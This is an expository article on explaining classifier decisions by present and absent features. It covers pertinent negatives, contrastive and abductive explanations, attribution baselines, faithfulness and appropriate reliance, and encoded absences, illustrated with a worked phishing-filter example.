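# Explaining AI classifications by present and absent features: how it is done, how to test it, and what it does to trust

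## What it means to justify a classification by what is there and what is missing

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. A mail filter labels each message "phishing" (a fraudulent attempt to get the reader's password or money) or "legitimate". A bank's model labels each loan application "approve" or "deny", and a handwriting network labels each image as one of ten digits. The model works on features, which are properties that vary between inputs, such as whether a message contains a link or how dark a pixel is. It typically uses them to compute a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score.

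A classification given without reasons leaves the person who receives it with nothing to check. An explanation is meant to fix this by naming features. Some are present in the input, such as a request for your password in an email classified as phishing. Others are absent but could have been there, such as your name in the greeting. People routinely give both kinds of reasons, but reasons from absence are harder to specify because every input lacks far more features than it has.

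### Flu or pneumonia

In medicine, a finding whose presence helps with a diagnosis is called a pertinent positive, and one whose absence helps is called a pertinent negative. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applied these terms to neural networks and illustrated them with a patient who has a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills. The three symptoms fit flu and pneumonia equally well, so a doctor's note that listed only those would support either diagnosis. The absence of sputum and chills makes flu more likely.

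A pertinent positive is a minimal set of present features that is enough to give the same classification. A pertinent negative is a minimal set of absent features that would change the classification if added. "Minimal" means that removing any feature from the set would leave the rest insufficient. A full explanation has the form "this input is in class y because these features are present and because those are absent". Dhurandhar and colleagues used numerical optimisation to find both sets for handwritten digits, company invoices and brain scans. In the images of digits, a black background pixel counts as an absent feature and ink counts as a present one. For a handwritten 3, the pertinent positive is a set of strokes that already looks like a 3, and the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would turn the digit into a 5.

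In the flu case, cough, cold and fever fit pneumonia just as well. They are "enough by themselves" for flu only because the test for a pertinent positive treats every feature outside the set as absent. A patient with only those three symptoms has no sputum or chills, so the positives implicitly include those absences.

Researchers who define explanations in formal logic use a stricter notion. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) reviews their definition of an abductive explanation as a minimal set of features whose values in the case at hand suffice for the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The three symptoms fail this standard because adding sputum and chills would overturn the diagnosis. To pass, the list has to include "no sputum" and "no chills" as findings. A claim that certain features suffice therefore depends on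 what it assumes about all the others. The same literature defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that would change the prediction if they took certain other values while the rest stayed fixed. This is similar to a pertinent negative but broader, because it allows features to be removed as well as added.

### Which missing things belong in an explanation

The patient with flu also lacks a snake bite, a broken leg and an allergy to penicillin. A text model may have a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, and any one message lacks nearly all of them. Philosophers encountered this problem well before anyone wanted explanations from neural networks. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) calls it the many absences problem.

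Their stock example is a bottle of milk that went off because Clover forgot to put it back in the fridge. The Queen did not put it back either, yet nobody would give that as the reason. The obvious test is a counterfactual, which changes the case to see whether the outcome changes too. This test cannot distinguish the two omissions, because the milk would have stayed fresh if either Clover or the Queen had put it away.

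One response, favoured by the philosopher David Lewis, is to count every absence. On his view it is strictly true that an absence of nerve gas is keeping us alive, but we have good conversational reasons not to mention it. Another response is to count only absences that are abnormal or that breach an expectation. This works for Clover, whose job was to put the milk away, but Lavelle and colleagues think it is too narrow. Many explanatory absences don't involve anyone failing to do something, and people can ask unusual questions for which the customary expectations would pick out the wrong absences.

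"Why did Bob fly to Paris?" may mean why he flew rather than taking the train, why he chose Paris over Rome, or why Bob went and not Alice. Each version sets what happened (the fact) against a different alternative (the foil) and calls for a different answer. The philosopher Peter Lipton had argued that a good answer cites a difference between the causal history of the fact and that of the foil. As he worded it, the difference had to be something present in the history of the fact. Lavelle and colleagues also allow the difference to be something missing from the history of the fact but present in that of the foil.

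Daisy's houseplant died because she did not water it. Everyone else on Earth also failed to water it, but the foil is the plant living on in Daisy's house under her care, and in that case Daisy waters it. If she had a housekeeper who looked after the plants, the foil would be different, and so would the absence that explains the death. The same reasoning rules out the absence of nerve gas as an answer to "Why are we alive?" That question has no specific foil, because there are many ways to be dead, so no particular absence answers it. If people in the next street are dying of nerve gas, the question does have a foil, and the absence of gas is the right answer unless we are immune, in which case it is false.

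This also explains why reasons from absence are so common. Any contrast can be reversed, so that a feature present in one case becomes a feature missing from the other. Suppose one bather plunges in to rescue a swimmer because he is confident in the water, while his friend stays on the beach. If we ask instead why the friend stayed, the answer is that he lacked that confidence.

For a classifier, the foil is the contrast class, the class against which someone explains the decision. Which absences matter depends on that class. The absence of sputum and chills helps explain why a diagnosis is flu and not pneumonia, but the missing sputum is irrelevant if the alternative is a broken leg. Dhurandhar and colleagues have the closest class in mind when they describe Steve as the tall man with long hair who does not wear glasses. They mention glasses because Bob, who is also tall and long-haired,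 wears them. They add that absences help most when two classes are close. Present features are enough to tell a microwave from an aeroplane, and a list of everything the microwave lacks would overwhelm the reader.

The class closest to the model's decision boundary may not be the one the person asking cares about, though. One of their experiments explained the risk ratings of a large company's invoices. A medium-risk invoice came from a vendor registered with the company, in a high-risk country, for a commodity on a list of risky ones. Its rating could have changed to low or high, and the method found that high was nearer, so it cited the vendor's absence from government lists of forbidden parties. The expert who reviewed the case agreed that such a listing would have blocked the invoice. This is a sound explanation of why the rating was not high, but it doesn't tell a vendor why the rating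 was not low.

Naming a contrast class does not always narrow the explanation to a single missing feature. "Legitimate" covers newsletters, notes from colleagues and bank statements, and each of these would have something that a given phishing message lacks. Naming the class shortens the list of missing features, and requiring a minimal set shortens it further, but several correct answers can remain, and whoever writes the explanation chooses among them.

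An explanation that cites an absence can also be wrong. Daisy's housekeeper admits that he did not water the plant but points out that it had botrytis, a fungal rot, and would have died anyway. Lavelle and colleagues draw a test from such cases, which is to supply the missing thing, keep everything else the same, and see whether the foil follows. The test is easier to run on a classifier than on a plant, because anyone with access to the model can add the missing feature and run the model again.

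### Missing evidence for, present evidence against

A pertinent negative is a feature whose absence supports the decision. It is easily confused with a feature that has a negative attribution. Many methods give each feature an attribution, a number for how much it raised or lowered the model's score, and people often call the features that lowered it "negative", even though those features are present.

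A handwritten 4 in Dhurandhar and colleagues illustrates both a present feature that counts against the classification and a pertinent negative, which is a feature that must be absent for the classification to hold. The upper left stroke of the 4 ends in a little curve to the right. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the network's score among the pixels, marks this curve as evidence against "4". The pertinent negative is a missing horizontal line that would make the digit a 9.

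To sort a feature, we first determine how its presence would affect the classification, then check whether it is present. A greeting by name makes a message look legitimate, so if a filter flags a message without one, the absence supports the verdict. If the flagged message does have one, the greeting is evidence against the verdict that other features outweighed. An absence can also count against the verdict, as when a flagged message lacks a suspicious attachment that would have strengthened the case.

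Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that a person who asks "why is this input in class y?" wants the evidence for y, so evidence against y is secondary. That seems right if the person only wants to understand the classification, but wrong if they have to decide whether to accept it, because the evidence against y might change their mind.

### Faithfulness and plausibility, trust and reliance

An explanation can convince people without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that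 a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

Self-explanations, the reasons a language model states for its own answers, carry the same risk. A model can write that a message "does not address you by name" because people usually write that about phishing, whether or not the missing greeting affected its answer. Asking readers whether the reason sounds right can't show whether it did. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement at all, because someone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would not need it. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and so leaves something out.

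*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that a list of features can mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they suffice for it. If a filter would flag a message for either of two faults, and the message has both, each fault suffices for the verdict, but the verdict depends on neither one alone. Explanations that cite absent features are ambiguous in another way. "It does not address you by name" may mean that a greeting by name would have reversed the verdict, or only that it would have lowered the score.

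Such differences matter legally in American consumer credit. A lender that rejects an applicant must state its principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues report that the official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The interpretation does not prescribe any one method for choosing them.

People also confuse trust with reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on decisions that people make with AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude, what a user feels or believes about a system, and reliance as behaviour, whether the user acts on its output. Trust often influences reliance, and according to *Trust in automation* (2004), an earlier review, it does so when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely. But people can also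 rely on a system they don't trust. One of the eight graduate students whom Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway, because at two in the morning there was nobody else to ask. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is.

The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. More trust or more reliance is therefore not good in itself. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output. Raees and Papangelis note that a user who accepts everything from a very accurate system will do well on the task without ever telling right output from wrong.

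An explanation can also improve users' reliance on a model without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would take the nicer-looking explanations as a sign of good output and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model produced its output.

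### A small message classifier

These distinctions are easier to see in an invented classifier small enough to check by hand. It checks a message for four features, gives each a value of 1 if present and 0 if absent, and multiplies that value by a fixed weight. Positive weights push towards "phishing" and negative weights towards "legitimate".

| Feature | Weight | In this message? |
|---|---|---|
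| Asks for a password | +2.0 | Present |
| Link does not match the sender | +1.5 | Present |
| Addresses the recipient by name | −1.8 | Absent |
| Comes from a known sender | −1.2 | Absent |

The classifier adds the results to a starting value of −1.0, which is therefore the score of a message with none of the four features. Any score above zero means "phishing", and anything else means "legitimate":

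Score = −1.0 + 2.0 × (asks for password) + 1.5 × (link does not match sender) − 1.8 × (addresses recipient by name) − 1.2 × (known sender)

The message in the table asks for a password and contains a link that does not match its sender. It does not address the recipient by name or come from a known sender. Its score is −1.0 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 2.5, and the classifier labels it phishing.

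## Computing which present and absent features to cite

With only four features, we can try every combination to find which to cite. A pertinent positive must produce the same class when all other features are absent. The password request alone scores −1.0 + 2.0 = 1.0, and the mismatched link alone scores −1.0 + 1.5 = 0.5. Both scores are above zero, so the message has two pertinent positives. "It asks for a password" and "its link does not match the sender" are equally correct explanations under this definition.

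For the pertinent negative, we keep the message as it is and add what it lacks:

| Added to the message | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | Phishing |
| Recipient's name | 0.7 | Phishing |
| Known sender | 1.3 | Phishing |
| Both | −0.5 | Legitimate |

Adding either feature alone doesn't change the class, but adding both does, so the pertinent negative is the pair. It means "flagged because not both were present". The wording "flagged because it does not use your name and does not come from a known sender" wrongly suggests that each absence was necessary, since the message's score stays above zero when only one feature is added.

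Four yes/no features have only 16 combinations, so a program can check them all. A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, each with many possible values, so a program has to search for the features to cite without trying every combination.

### The contrastive explanations method

Dhurandhar and colleagues wrote the search as two optimisation problems and named the result the contrastive explanations method (CEM). Each problem looks for a list of numbers, δ (delta), with one entry per feature. To find a pertinent negative for an input x, CEM minimises

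c × L(x + δ) + β × Σ|δᵢ| + Σδᵢ² + γ × R(x + δ)

Here x + δ is the input with the additions, and c, β and γ set how much each term counts.

The first term, L, favors a change of class. It equals the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, but is never less than −κ (kappa). While the original class leads, L is positive, and the search can lower it by closing the gap. L stops falling once another class leads by κ. This is a hinge loss, and κ is its confidence margin. In the message filter, we can treat the score as the score for "phishing" and fix the score for "legitimate" at zero. With κ = 0, adding both the name and the known sender is enough. With κ = 1, "legitimate" would have to lead by one point, which no addition achieves, so the message has no pertinent negative at that margin.

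The second and third terms form an elastic net penalty. The penalty on absolute values pushes small entries of δ to exactly zero, which keeps the list of cited features short. The penalty on squared values discourages large changes to any one feature.

The last term, R, keeps the changed input realistic. It uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild typical inputs. The autoencoder rebuilds typical inputs more accurately than unusual ones, so R measures the difference between x + δ and its reconstruction. If no good autoencoder is available, setting γ to zero removes the term.

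CEM also restricts δ. For a pertinent negative, δ may only add to the input, so in an image of a digit it can turn background into ink but cannot erase ink. For a pertinent positive, δ may only keep parts of the original input. The search for a pertinent positive uses the same penalties, but the classifier receives δ alone, with everything else blank, and the loss falls until the original class leads every other class by κ. Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that attacks on neural networks use similar mathematics to look for small changes that cause an error. Those attacks can add and delete at the same time, so their output does not separate into present and absent features.

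The margin κ also affects the pertinent positive. With κ = 0, either the password request or the link alone is enough for the message filter. With κ = 0.8, only the password request is enough alone, and with κ = 1.5, both are needed. A person who reads "these features are enough" should therefore know what margin the method required.

To solve each problem, CEM takes a small step to lower the objective, then shrinks every entry of δ towards zero and moves any entry outside the permitted range back into it. It does this 1,000 times for each of nine values of c. If no step has changed the class, CEM multiplies c by ten. Of all the changes that meet the class condition, it keeps the one with the smallest penalty.

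Anyone can check the search's result by running the classifier again. The result is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible answer, because a step-by-step search through a neural network can settle on a solution that is only better than those close to it. The search also works with continuous numbers, so on the message filter, with β = 0.1 and κ = 0, the smallest change that reaches "legitimate" would add about 0.97 of a name and 0.63 of a known sender. Somebody has to round these amounts to whole features and check the class again.

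### Digits, invoices and brain scans

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested CEM on three kinds of data. The first was images of handwritten digits, which a network classified with 99.4 per cent accuracy. The additions CEM found look sensible. For example, a second loop turns a 0 into an 8, and a loop at the bottom of a 1 turns it into a 6. The autoencoder made the results easier to recognise, but they were not always strictly minimal. For one image of a 2, a small part of the tail was enough for the network to give the same answer, but with the autoencoder CEM returned a thicker tail and more of the curve.

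The network that rated invoices for risk was 91.6 per cent accurate. In one high-risk case, the pertinent positive was unusually high spending with the vendor, a risky commodity and an address that was only a post office box. The pertinent negative was that the vendor was not registered with the company and had no number from a business directory. Experts reviewed the explanations of 45 invoices and accepted 90.3 per cent of the pertinent positives and 94.7 per cent of the pertinent negatives. They accepted 88.2 per cent of the features that layer-wise relevance propagation marked as supporting the class, and 86.6 per cent of those from LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single input. The gap between 90.3 and 88.2 per cent is about one invoice in 45. A conference reviewer of the paper by Dhurandhar and colleagues doubted that such differences were statistically significant and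 remarked that the experts seemed to like everything the algorithm showed them.

The third test used brain scans of 147 people with autism and 146 without. In four of the five people whom the classifier labelled autistic, the pertinent positives were mostly connections in the visual network. In all five, the pertinent negatives were mostly in the default mode network, a group of regions that is active at rest. Dhurandhar and colleagues cite the agreement with earlier autism research as support for CEM. But the classifier was right only about 61 per cent of the time. A faithful explanation of such a weak model need not match the neuroscience, so the agreement is better evidence that the explanations are plausible than that they are faithful.

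They also fed every explanation back into its classifier. On all three data sets, each pertinent positive kept the class and each pertinent negative changed it. This is a useful check that the search worked, though CEM selects its explanations by this same condition. It does not show that the network relied on those features when it processed the original input.

One reviewer also found the pertinent positives much harder to interpret than the pertinent negatives, and objected that the main paper did not discuss how to choose c, β and γ. Another saw no principled way to tell when the autoencoder is necessary. Anyone who uses CEM has to set these parameters and decide whether to include the autoencoder, and these choices affect which features it cites.

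### How the baseline decides whether an absence gets credit

CEM returns sets of features, while attribution methods give each feature a number. Most attribution methods compute that number by removing features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods work by removing features and differ only in how they remove a feature, which model output they examine, and how they combine the results into a number or a set.

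Most models cannot run with a feature left out, so removing a feature means replacing its value with a substitute, called the baseline. Suppose the baseline for the message filter is zero for every feature. Removing the password request changes its value from 1 to 0 and lowers the score by 2.0. The name feature is already 0 because the message contains no name, so replacing it with the baseline changes nothing. The missing name therefore gets an attribution of 0, even though adding a name would lower the score by 1.8.

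Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, prove that some attribution methods always give zero to a feature at its baseline, however much the feature matters. These are the methods that multiply the difference between a feature's value and its baseline by another term. They include layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from the baseline to the input. The paper proves the same for Shapley values with a single fixed baseline.

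A different baseline can give absences credit. The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. To explain a classification, we begin with no knowledge of the input and reveal its features one at a time. Each revelation changes the expected score, and a feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders. For an unrevealed feature, we average over a set of reference messages. If the model is linear and the features are independent, revealing a feature replaces its average with its actual value and changes nothing else. The order then makes no difference, and the Shapley value is

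weight × (value − average)

Suppose 5 per cent of the reference messages ask for a password, 10 per cent have a mismatched link, 60 per cent address the recipient by name and 70 per cent come from a known sender. The missing name then gets −1.8 × (0 − 0.6) = 1.08. The next table compares this average baseline with two fixed baselines, the all-zero message and a typical legitimate message that has a name and a known sender but neither warning sign.

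| | All-zero baseline | Average of reference messages | Typical legitimate message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a password | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Link does not match the sender | 1.50 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| No name | 0 | 1.08 | 1.80 |
| Unknown sender | 0 | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| Score of the baseline | −1.00 | −2.67 | −4.00 |

In each column, the four attributions add up to the difference between the message's score, 2.5, and the baseline's score. All three columns are correct for the same model and message, but each compares the message with a different baseline, so the baseline serves much the same purpose as a contrast class. The choice of reference data matters just as much. If only one message in ten used a name, as might happen in a folder of bulk mail, the credit for the missing name would fall from 1.08 to 0.18.

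An attribution is also a poor guide to the effect of adding a feature. Adding both absent features lowers the message's score of 2.5 by 3.0, which changes its class. The Shapley values of the two absences, 1.08 and 0.84, sum to only 1.92. Subtracting that from 2.5 gives 0.58, which would wrongly suggest that the message would still be classified as phishing. The Shapley values are smaller because they measure the distance from an average message, and the name feature already averages 0.6 across messages.

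Independence is a strong assumption here, because people who know you are more likely to use your name. Covert and colleagues argue that the only approach consistent with the rules of probability is to fill in a removed feature according to how likely each value is given the remaining features. But this changes what the numbers mean. A message from an unknown sender is less likely to include your name, so the unknown sender is given some of the credit for the missing name, even if the model gives the sender a weight of zero.

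### What "absent" means in a table

The original version of CEM treats a value of zero as absent for every feature. That makes sense for ink on a black background, but no loan applicant has an age of zero. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2019) replaces zero with a base value for each column of a table. Ideally, the user supplies these values. Otherwise, the method uses the median for numbers and the most common value for categories, on the reasoning that typical values carry the least information. For example, most people in a set of health records do not have cancer, so "no cancer" is the base value and "cancer" counts as present.

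"Adding" then means moving a feature further from its base value, and "keeping" means leaving it no further from that value than it was in the input. For categorical features, the method places each value on a scale from 0 to 1 by rarity, so values that occur 11, 6 and 1 times go to 0, 0.5 and 1. The search runs on that scale and rounds to the nearest real category before each query to the model. The method needs only the model's class probabilities. It estimates which direction to move in by making small random changes to the input and comparing the outputs, so it also works for models such as decision trees, which have no usable gradients.

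This definition can move an absence from the absent half of the explanation to the present half. Most of our reference messages come from known senders and use a name, so the most-common-value rule makes "known sender" and "has a name" the base values. The flagged message departs from the base on all four features. Its missing name now counts as something present, and since a yes/no feature can't move any further from its base, the message has no pertinent negative. The pertinent positives change too. The base message scores −4.0, and at least three of the four departures are needed to bring the score above zero, though any three will do. The password request was enough by itself when "absent" meant zero, but now it needs two other features, at least one of them an absence.

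The German Credit data, a public set of loan applications, shows the same shift in meaning. For one rejected applicant, the pertinent negative was more money in the checking account, a lower instalment rate and no financial dependants. The last two are reductions in the everyday sense, but they count as additions because they move the application away from the typical one. An explanation written for the applicant should describe the pertinent negative as what would have to change, not as what was missing.

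In tests on five public data sets, every explanation the method returned passed the class check. LIME does not produce pertinent negatives, so the researchers built substitutes from its output. On German Credit with a decision tree, only 10.2 per cent of these substitutes changed the class. A finance expert reviewed 50 explanations without knowing which method had produced each one, and judged 41 of the new method's pertinent positives and 39 of its pertinent negatives reasonable, compared with 34 and 15 for LIME. LIME was not designed for this task, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it.

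An explanation can pass the class check and still cite features that a better search would have left out. The researchers also compared the top-ranked features with those of the closest valid example they could find, as a stand-in for the ideal answer. For pertinent negatives on German Credit with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, only about 30 per cent of the top-ranked features matched, even though every one of those pertinent negatives changed the class.

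### Missing words and black pixels

If a text classifier receives a table of word counts, every word in its vocabulary has a column, so a method can change a missing word's count from 0 to 1. But a network that reads the message as a sequence has no input for missing words, so an attribution method that scores each word in the message cannot score a missing greeting. To cite one, somebody has to choose a candidate phrase and where to insert it, then run the model again. "Dear Maria" and "Hi Maria!" might have different effects, and the search can only find absences on the list of candidates.

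Image methods usually represent a missing feature with a black pixel, which is convenient because its value is zero. This is a poor choice for three reasons. First, black can be part of the object. Hsieh and colleagues give the example of a dark-coloured dog. A method with a black baseline will tend to leave the dog out of the explanation because its pixels are already close to the baseline. Second, a classifier may assign a blank image to some class with high confidence, so the baseline is not neutral. Third, an image with black patches may be unlike anything in the training data, which also causes problems for tests of explanations.

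Whether layer-wise relevance propagation can credit an absence, such as a missing stroke, depends on how the pixel values are scaled, which is an even more arbitrary choice. Hsieh and colleagues attribute a disagreement between two earlier papers to a difference in scaling that no viewer would notice. One paper shifted the pixel values to have a mean of zero, so black background pixels were nonzero and could receive credit. The other used values from 0 to 1, so the background was exactly zero and never received any.

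Covert and colleagues list many alternatives to filling a removed region with black. Some methods blur the region, some extend the neighbouring pixels into it, and some fill it with realistic content from a generative model. Each has its own bias. Blurring an image that is already blurred removes nothing, and a generative model adds content typical of its training data.

Pertinent negatives are even harder to compute for colour photographs, because brightening a pixel is not the same as adding something to the image. *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes how this goes wrong when an object is darker than its background. Raising the object's pixels towards the background colour makes it disappear, but the method would still report an addition.

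They define addition through attributes that people recognise. For photographs of faces, they trained separate classifiers for features such as lipstick or hair colour, so that a higher output means more of the attribute. The search adjusts the internal settings of an image generator that they trained on similar photographs, which keeps the result more realistic than editing pixels directly. The objective penalises any attribute that falls below its original level and favours raising as few attributes as possible. It also rewards a change of class and keeps the new image close to the original. The method produces a new face and a list of the attributes it has that the original lacked. For a pertinent positive, the method still keeps pieces of the original image, in small patches called superpixels.

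This makes the cited absences much easier to name, but the explanation now also depends on the generator and the attribute classifiers, either of which can be wrong. The method can cite only attributes that somebody has defined or has recognised among the generator's settings. The objective penalises removing an attribute but does not forbid it, so each result needs checking to confirm that nothing was removed.

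### Disturbing features instead of removing them

Hsieh and colleagues avoid the baseline. They take a set of features, hold everything else fixed, and look for the smallest disturbance within the set that changes the predicted class. If a small disturbance is enough, the set is relevant. They also do the reverse, holding the set fixed and disturbing everything else. If the class changes only under a large disturbance, the set is nearly sufficient for the prediction.

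A black pixel can be relevant under this definition because turning it white may change the digit. On images of digits, the method highlights both strokes and gaps. It can also explain why an image was not given a particular other label. For a 7, it answers "why not a 9?" by highlighting the empty area at the upper left, where a stroke would close the loop, and "why not a 2?" by highlighting the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would form the base.

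We can do the same calculation for the message filter if we let its features vary continuously. For a given set of features, the smallest disturbance that brings the score to zero is 2.5 divided by the square root of the sum of their squared weights. This is 1.00 for the two present features and 1.16 for the two absent ones. The most sensitive pair is the password request and the missing name, at 0.93. The method therefore mixes present and absent features without labeling them, so a person looking at a highlighted region has to work out whether it matters for what it contains or what it lacks.

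Finding the exact smallest disturbance is intractable for modern networks, so Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with an attack algorithm. The attack can show that a disturbance is large enough to change the classification, but not that every smaller one would fail, and a region that looks irrelevant may only have resisted this particular attack. The explanations are also unstable. When the researchers searched for slightly altered images of digits that would change the explanation most, an average of 61 per cent of the highlighted features dropped out. The most stable method they tested lost 20 per cent, and a random choice of features lost 85 per cent. Explaining one large photograph took over two minutes, while the simplest gradient method took a fraction of a second. In text, the method disturbs the numbers that represent the words already in the sentence, so it cannot identify a missing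 greeting either.

### Reasons that hold whatever the other features are

The strictest approach uses formal logic to prove which features explain a classification, instead of searching for them approximately. As in the flu case, an abductive explanation lists features that guarantee the class whatever the other features are, while a contrastive explanation lists features whose change could alter the class. Either kind can include an absent feature, such as "has no name".

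*On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (Béjar, Morgado and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that if a set of features suffices, any larger set that contains it does too. We can therefore find a minimal set by starting with all the features and trying to drop them one at a time. For the message filter, we start with the password request, the link, the missing name and the unknown sender. If we drop the link, the worst case is a message without one, which scores 1.0 and is still phishing, so the explanation doesn't need the link. If we also drop the password request, the score can fall to −1.0. Dropping the missing name instead allows a score of −0.8, and dropping the unknown sender allows −0.2. These three features therefore have to stay, and the explanation is "it asks for a password, does not use your name and does not come from a known sender".

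If we had tried to drop a different feature first, we would have reached a different answer, because any three of the four features form an abductive explanation and no two are enough. Since only two of the four are present, every abductive explanation for this verdict includes at least one absence. The pertinent positive "it asks for a password" depended on an absence without stating it, as did the three flu symptoms.

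Changing one of the four features is not enough to make the message legitimate, but changing any two is, so the contrastive explanations are the six possible pairs. Five of these pairs involve removing at least one warning sign. The sixth is the missing name and the missing known sender, which is the pertinent negative we found by adding features.

The list of abductive explanations and the list of contrastive explanations determine each other. Each abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that includes at least one from every contrastive explanation, and the reverse also holds. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) notes that algorithms for listing all the explanations of a decision rely on this relationship. A complete list removes the arbitrary choice of which explanation to give. A reader who sees all four abductive explanations also learns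 that no single feature was indispensable.

With more than two classes, an explanation must address the specific class the person is asking about. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) uses the example of a classifier that distinguishes three types of disease and a patient it assigns to type 2. The smallest change that would alter the diagnosis may lead to type 1, which would not explain why the patient was not assigned to type 0. To explain that, the method merges types 1 and 2 into a class "not type 0" and looks for the smallest change that moves the patient out of that class and into type 0. A vendor who wants to know why an invoice was not classified as low risk needs this kind of explanation.

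Béjar and colleagues also separate an absent feature from an unknown one. If the mail system has lost the record of who sent the message, entering 0 for "unknown sender" would treat missing data as a fact about the message. Their method leaves the feature open and considers both possibilities, which here give scores of 2.5 and 1.3. Both scores mean phishing, so the classification doesn't change. The only abductive explanation left is the password request, the link and the missing name, because an explanation can't cite a feature whose value is unknown.

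A proven explanation must hold whatever the other features are, even in combinations that never occur in practice. This makes explanations longer, although Béjar and colleagues allow users to rule out impossible inputs. The explanation of our message already needs three features out of four, and one that lists most of the pixels in a photograph would not be useful. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses larger units, concepts instead of pixels. However, its contrastive explanations identify concepts whose erasure changes the prediction, and only concepts that the image already contains can be erased. Proven explanations can also be slow to compute. A computer can find them quickly for some types of model, including decision trees, but Hsieh and colleagues judged the available proof methods too slow and too imprecise for large neural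 networks, so they used an attack that can miss things.

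## Finding absences that a neural network has learned to use

We can't learn about the concepts a photograph lacks by erasing the ones it contains. The message filter has an input for the recipient's name, so we can see that the name is missing and calculate what adding it would do. But a network that recognises dog breeds receives only pixels, and none of them stands for "the snout of some other breed". If the network has learned to use the absence of such features, we have to find out which ones.

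### Why a heat map misses them

An attribution heat map colours each pixel of the input according to how much it raised or lowered the score of a class. Suppose a network labels a photograph "Irish setter" partly because the dog has a setter's snout and feet, and partly because no spaniel's snout appears. The map can highlight the setter's snout and feet, but not the absence of a spaniel's snout, because no pixels show one.

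Handwritten digits are a partial exception because a missing stroke, unlike a missing snout in a photograph, would lie in a particular place. A method can therefore highlight the black pixels there, as Hsieh and colleagues did for the gap at the upper left of a 7.

Negative attributions don't reveal absences either, because they describe things that are in the image. Many heat maps also show only the size of each attribution, not its sign, so viewers can't tell evidence for the class from evidence against it.

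Feature visualisation, another common technique, also misses absences. It looks for the images or patches that most activate a single unit, or neuron. A unit is one of the many values a network computes between the input and the class scores, and its value for a given input is its activation. If spaniel snouts suppress a unit, the images that activate it most will not contain any. Someone who sees a page full of setters will conclude that the unit detects setters, and will not learn that spaniel snouts suppress it.

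### How a unit can respond to something missing

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this other half an encoded absence. A unit encodes the absence of a concept, for a given input, if adding the concept while keeping everything else the same lowers the unit's activation:

activation (input with the concept) < activation (input without it)

A concept here is any family of patterns that affect the unit in the same way. People add descriptive names such as "dog snout" afterwards. The definition also covers the network's outputs, such as the phishing score in our message filter. Adding the recipient's name lowers that score, so the score encodes the absence of the name.

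To build a unit that responds to a concept's absence, a network needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and a source of positive activation. The positive activation is needed because many networks apply ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero before passing it on. If a unit is already at zero, suppressing it further changes nothing in later layers.

A unit might add 2 when it receives a signal for a setter's coat and subtract 3 when it receives one for a spaniel's snout. With the coat alone, it outputs 2. With both, the sum is −1, and the unit outputs 0 because the sum is negative. It also outputs 0 with the snout alone or with neither. The unit is therefore active only when the coat is present and the snout is absent. The positive activation can also come from an average over the previous layer or from a constant that the network adds to every input.

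Fruit flies have neurons that work in much the same way. Rightward motion activates them and leftward motion inhibits them. This helps the fly distinguish something moving to the right from a predator coming straight at it, whose outline expands in several directions at once.

This arithmetic proves that a network can encode an absence. To test whether a network learns to do so in training, Hesse and colleagues trained a very small one to decide whether an image contained a green pixel. Each of the 20,000 training images had 8 to 12 coloured pixels containing no green, and half also had one green pixel. The number of other pixels followed the same distribution in both classes, so only the green pixel distinguished them.

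In the trained network, the output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from a channel that responded to red and blue and a negative weight from a channel that responded to green. (A channel applies the same detector at every position in an image.) Adding a green pixel lowered this output from an average of 0.22 to −0.11. But when the researchers used integrated gradients to make a heat map of an image without green, the map highlighted the red and blue pixels. These pixels raise the output, but they are equally common in both classes, so they don't indicate which class is correct.

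The other output, for "green pixel", had learned roughly the reverse weights, so red pixels lowered it. It therefore encodes the absence of red under the definition, although red has no bearing on the right answer. An encoded absence describes what the network computes, but it can be a poor reason for a decision. The network was so simple that training sometimes failed, and the researchers reported the best of five attempts. The experiment shows that training can produce an encoded absence, but not how often this happens.

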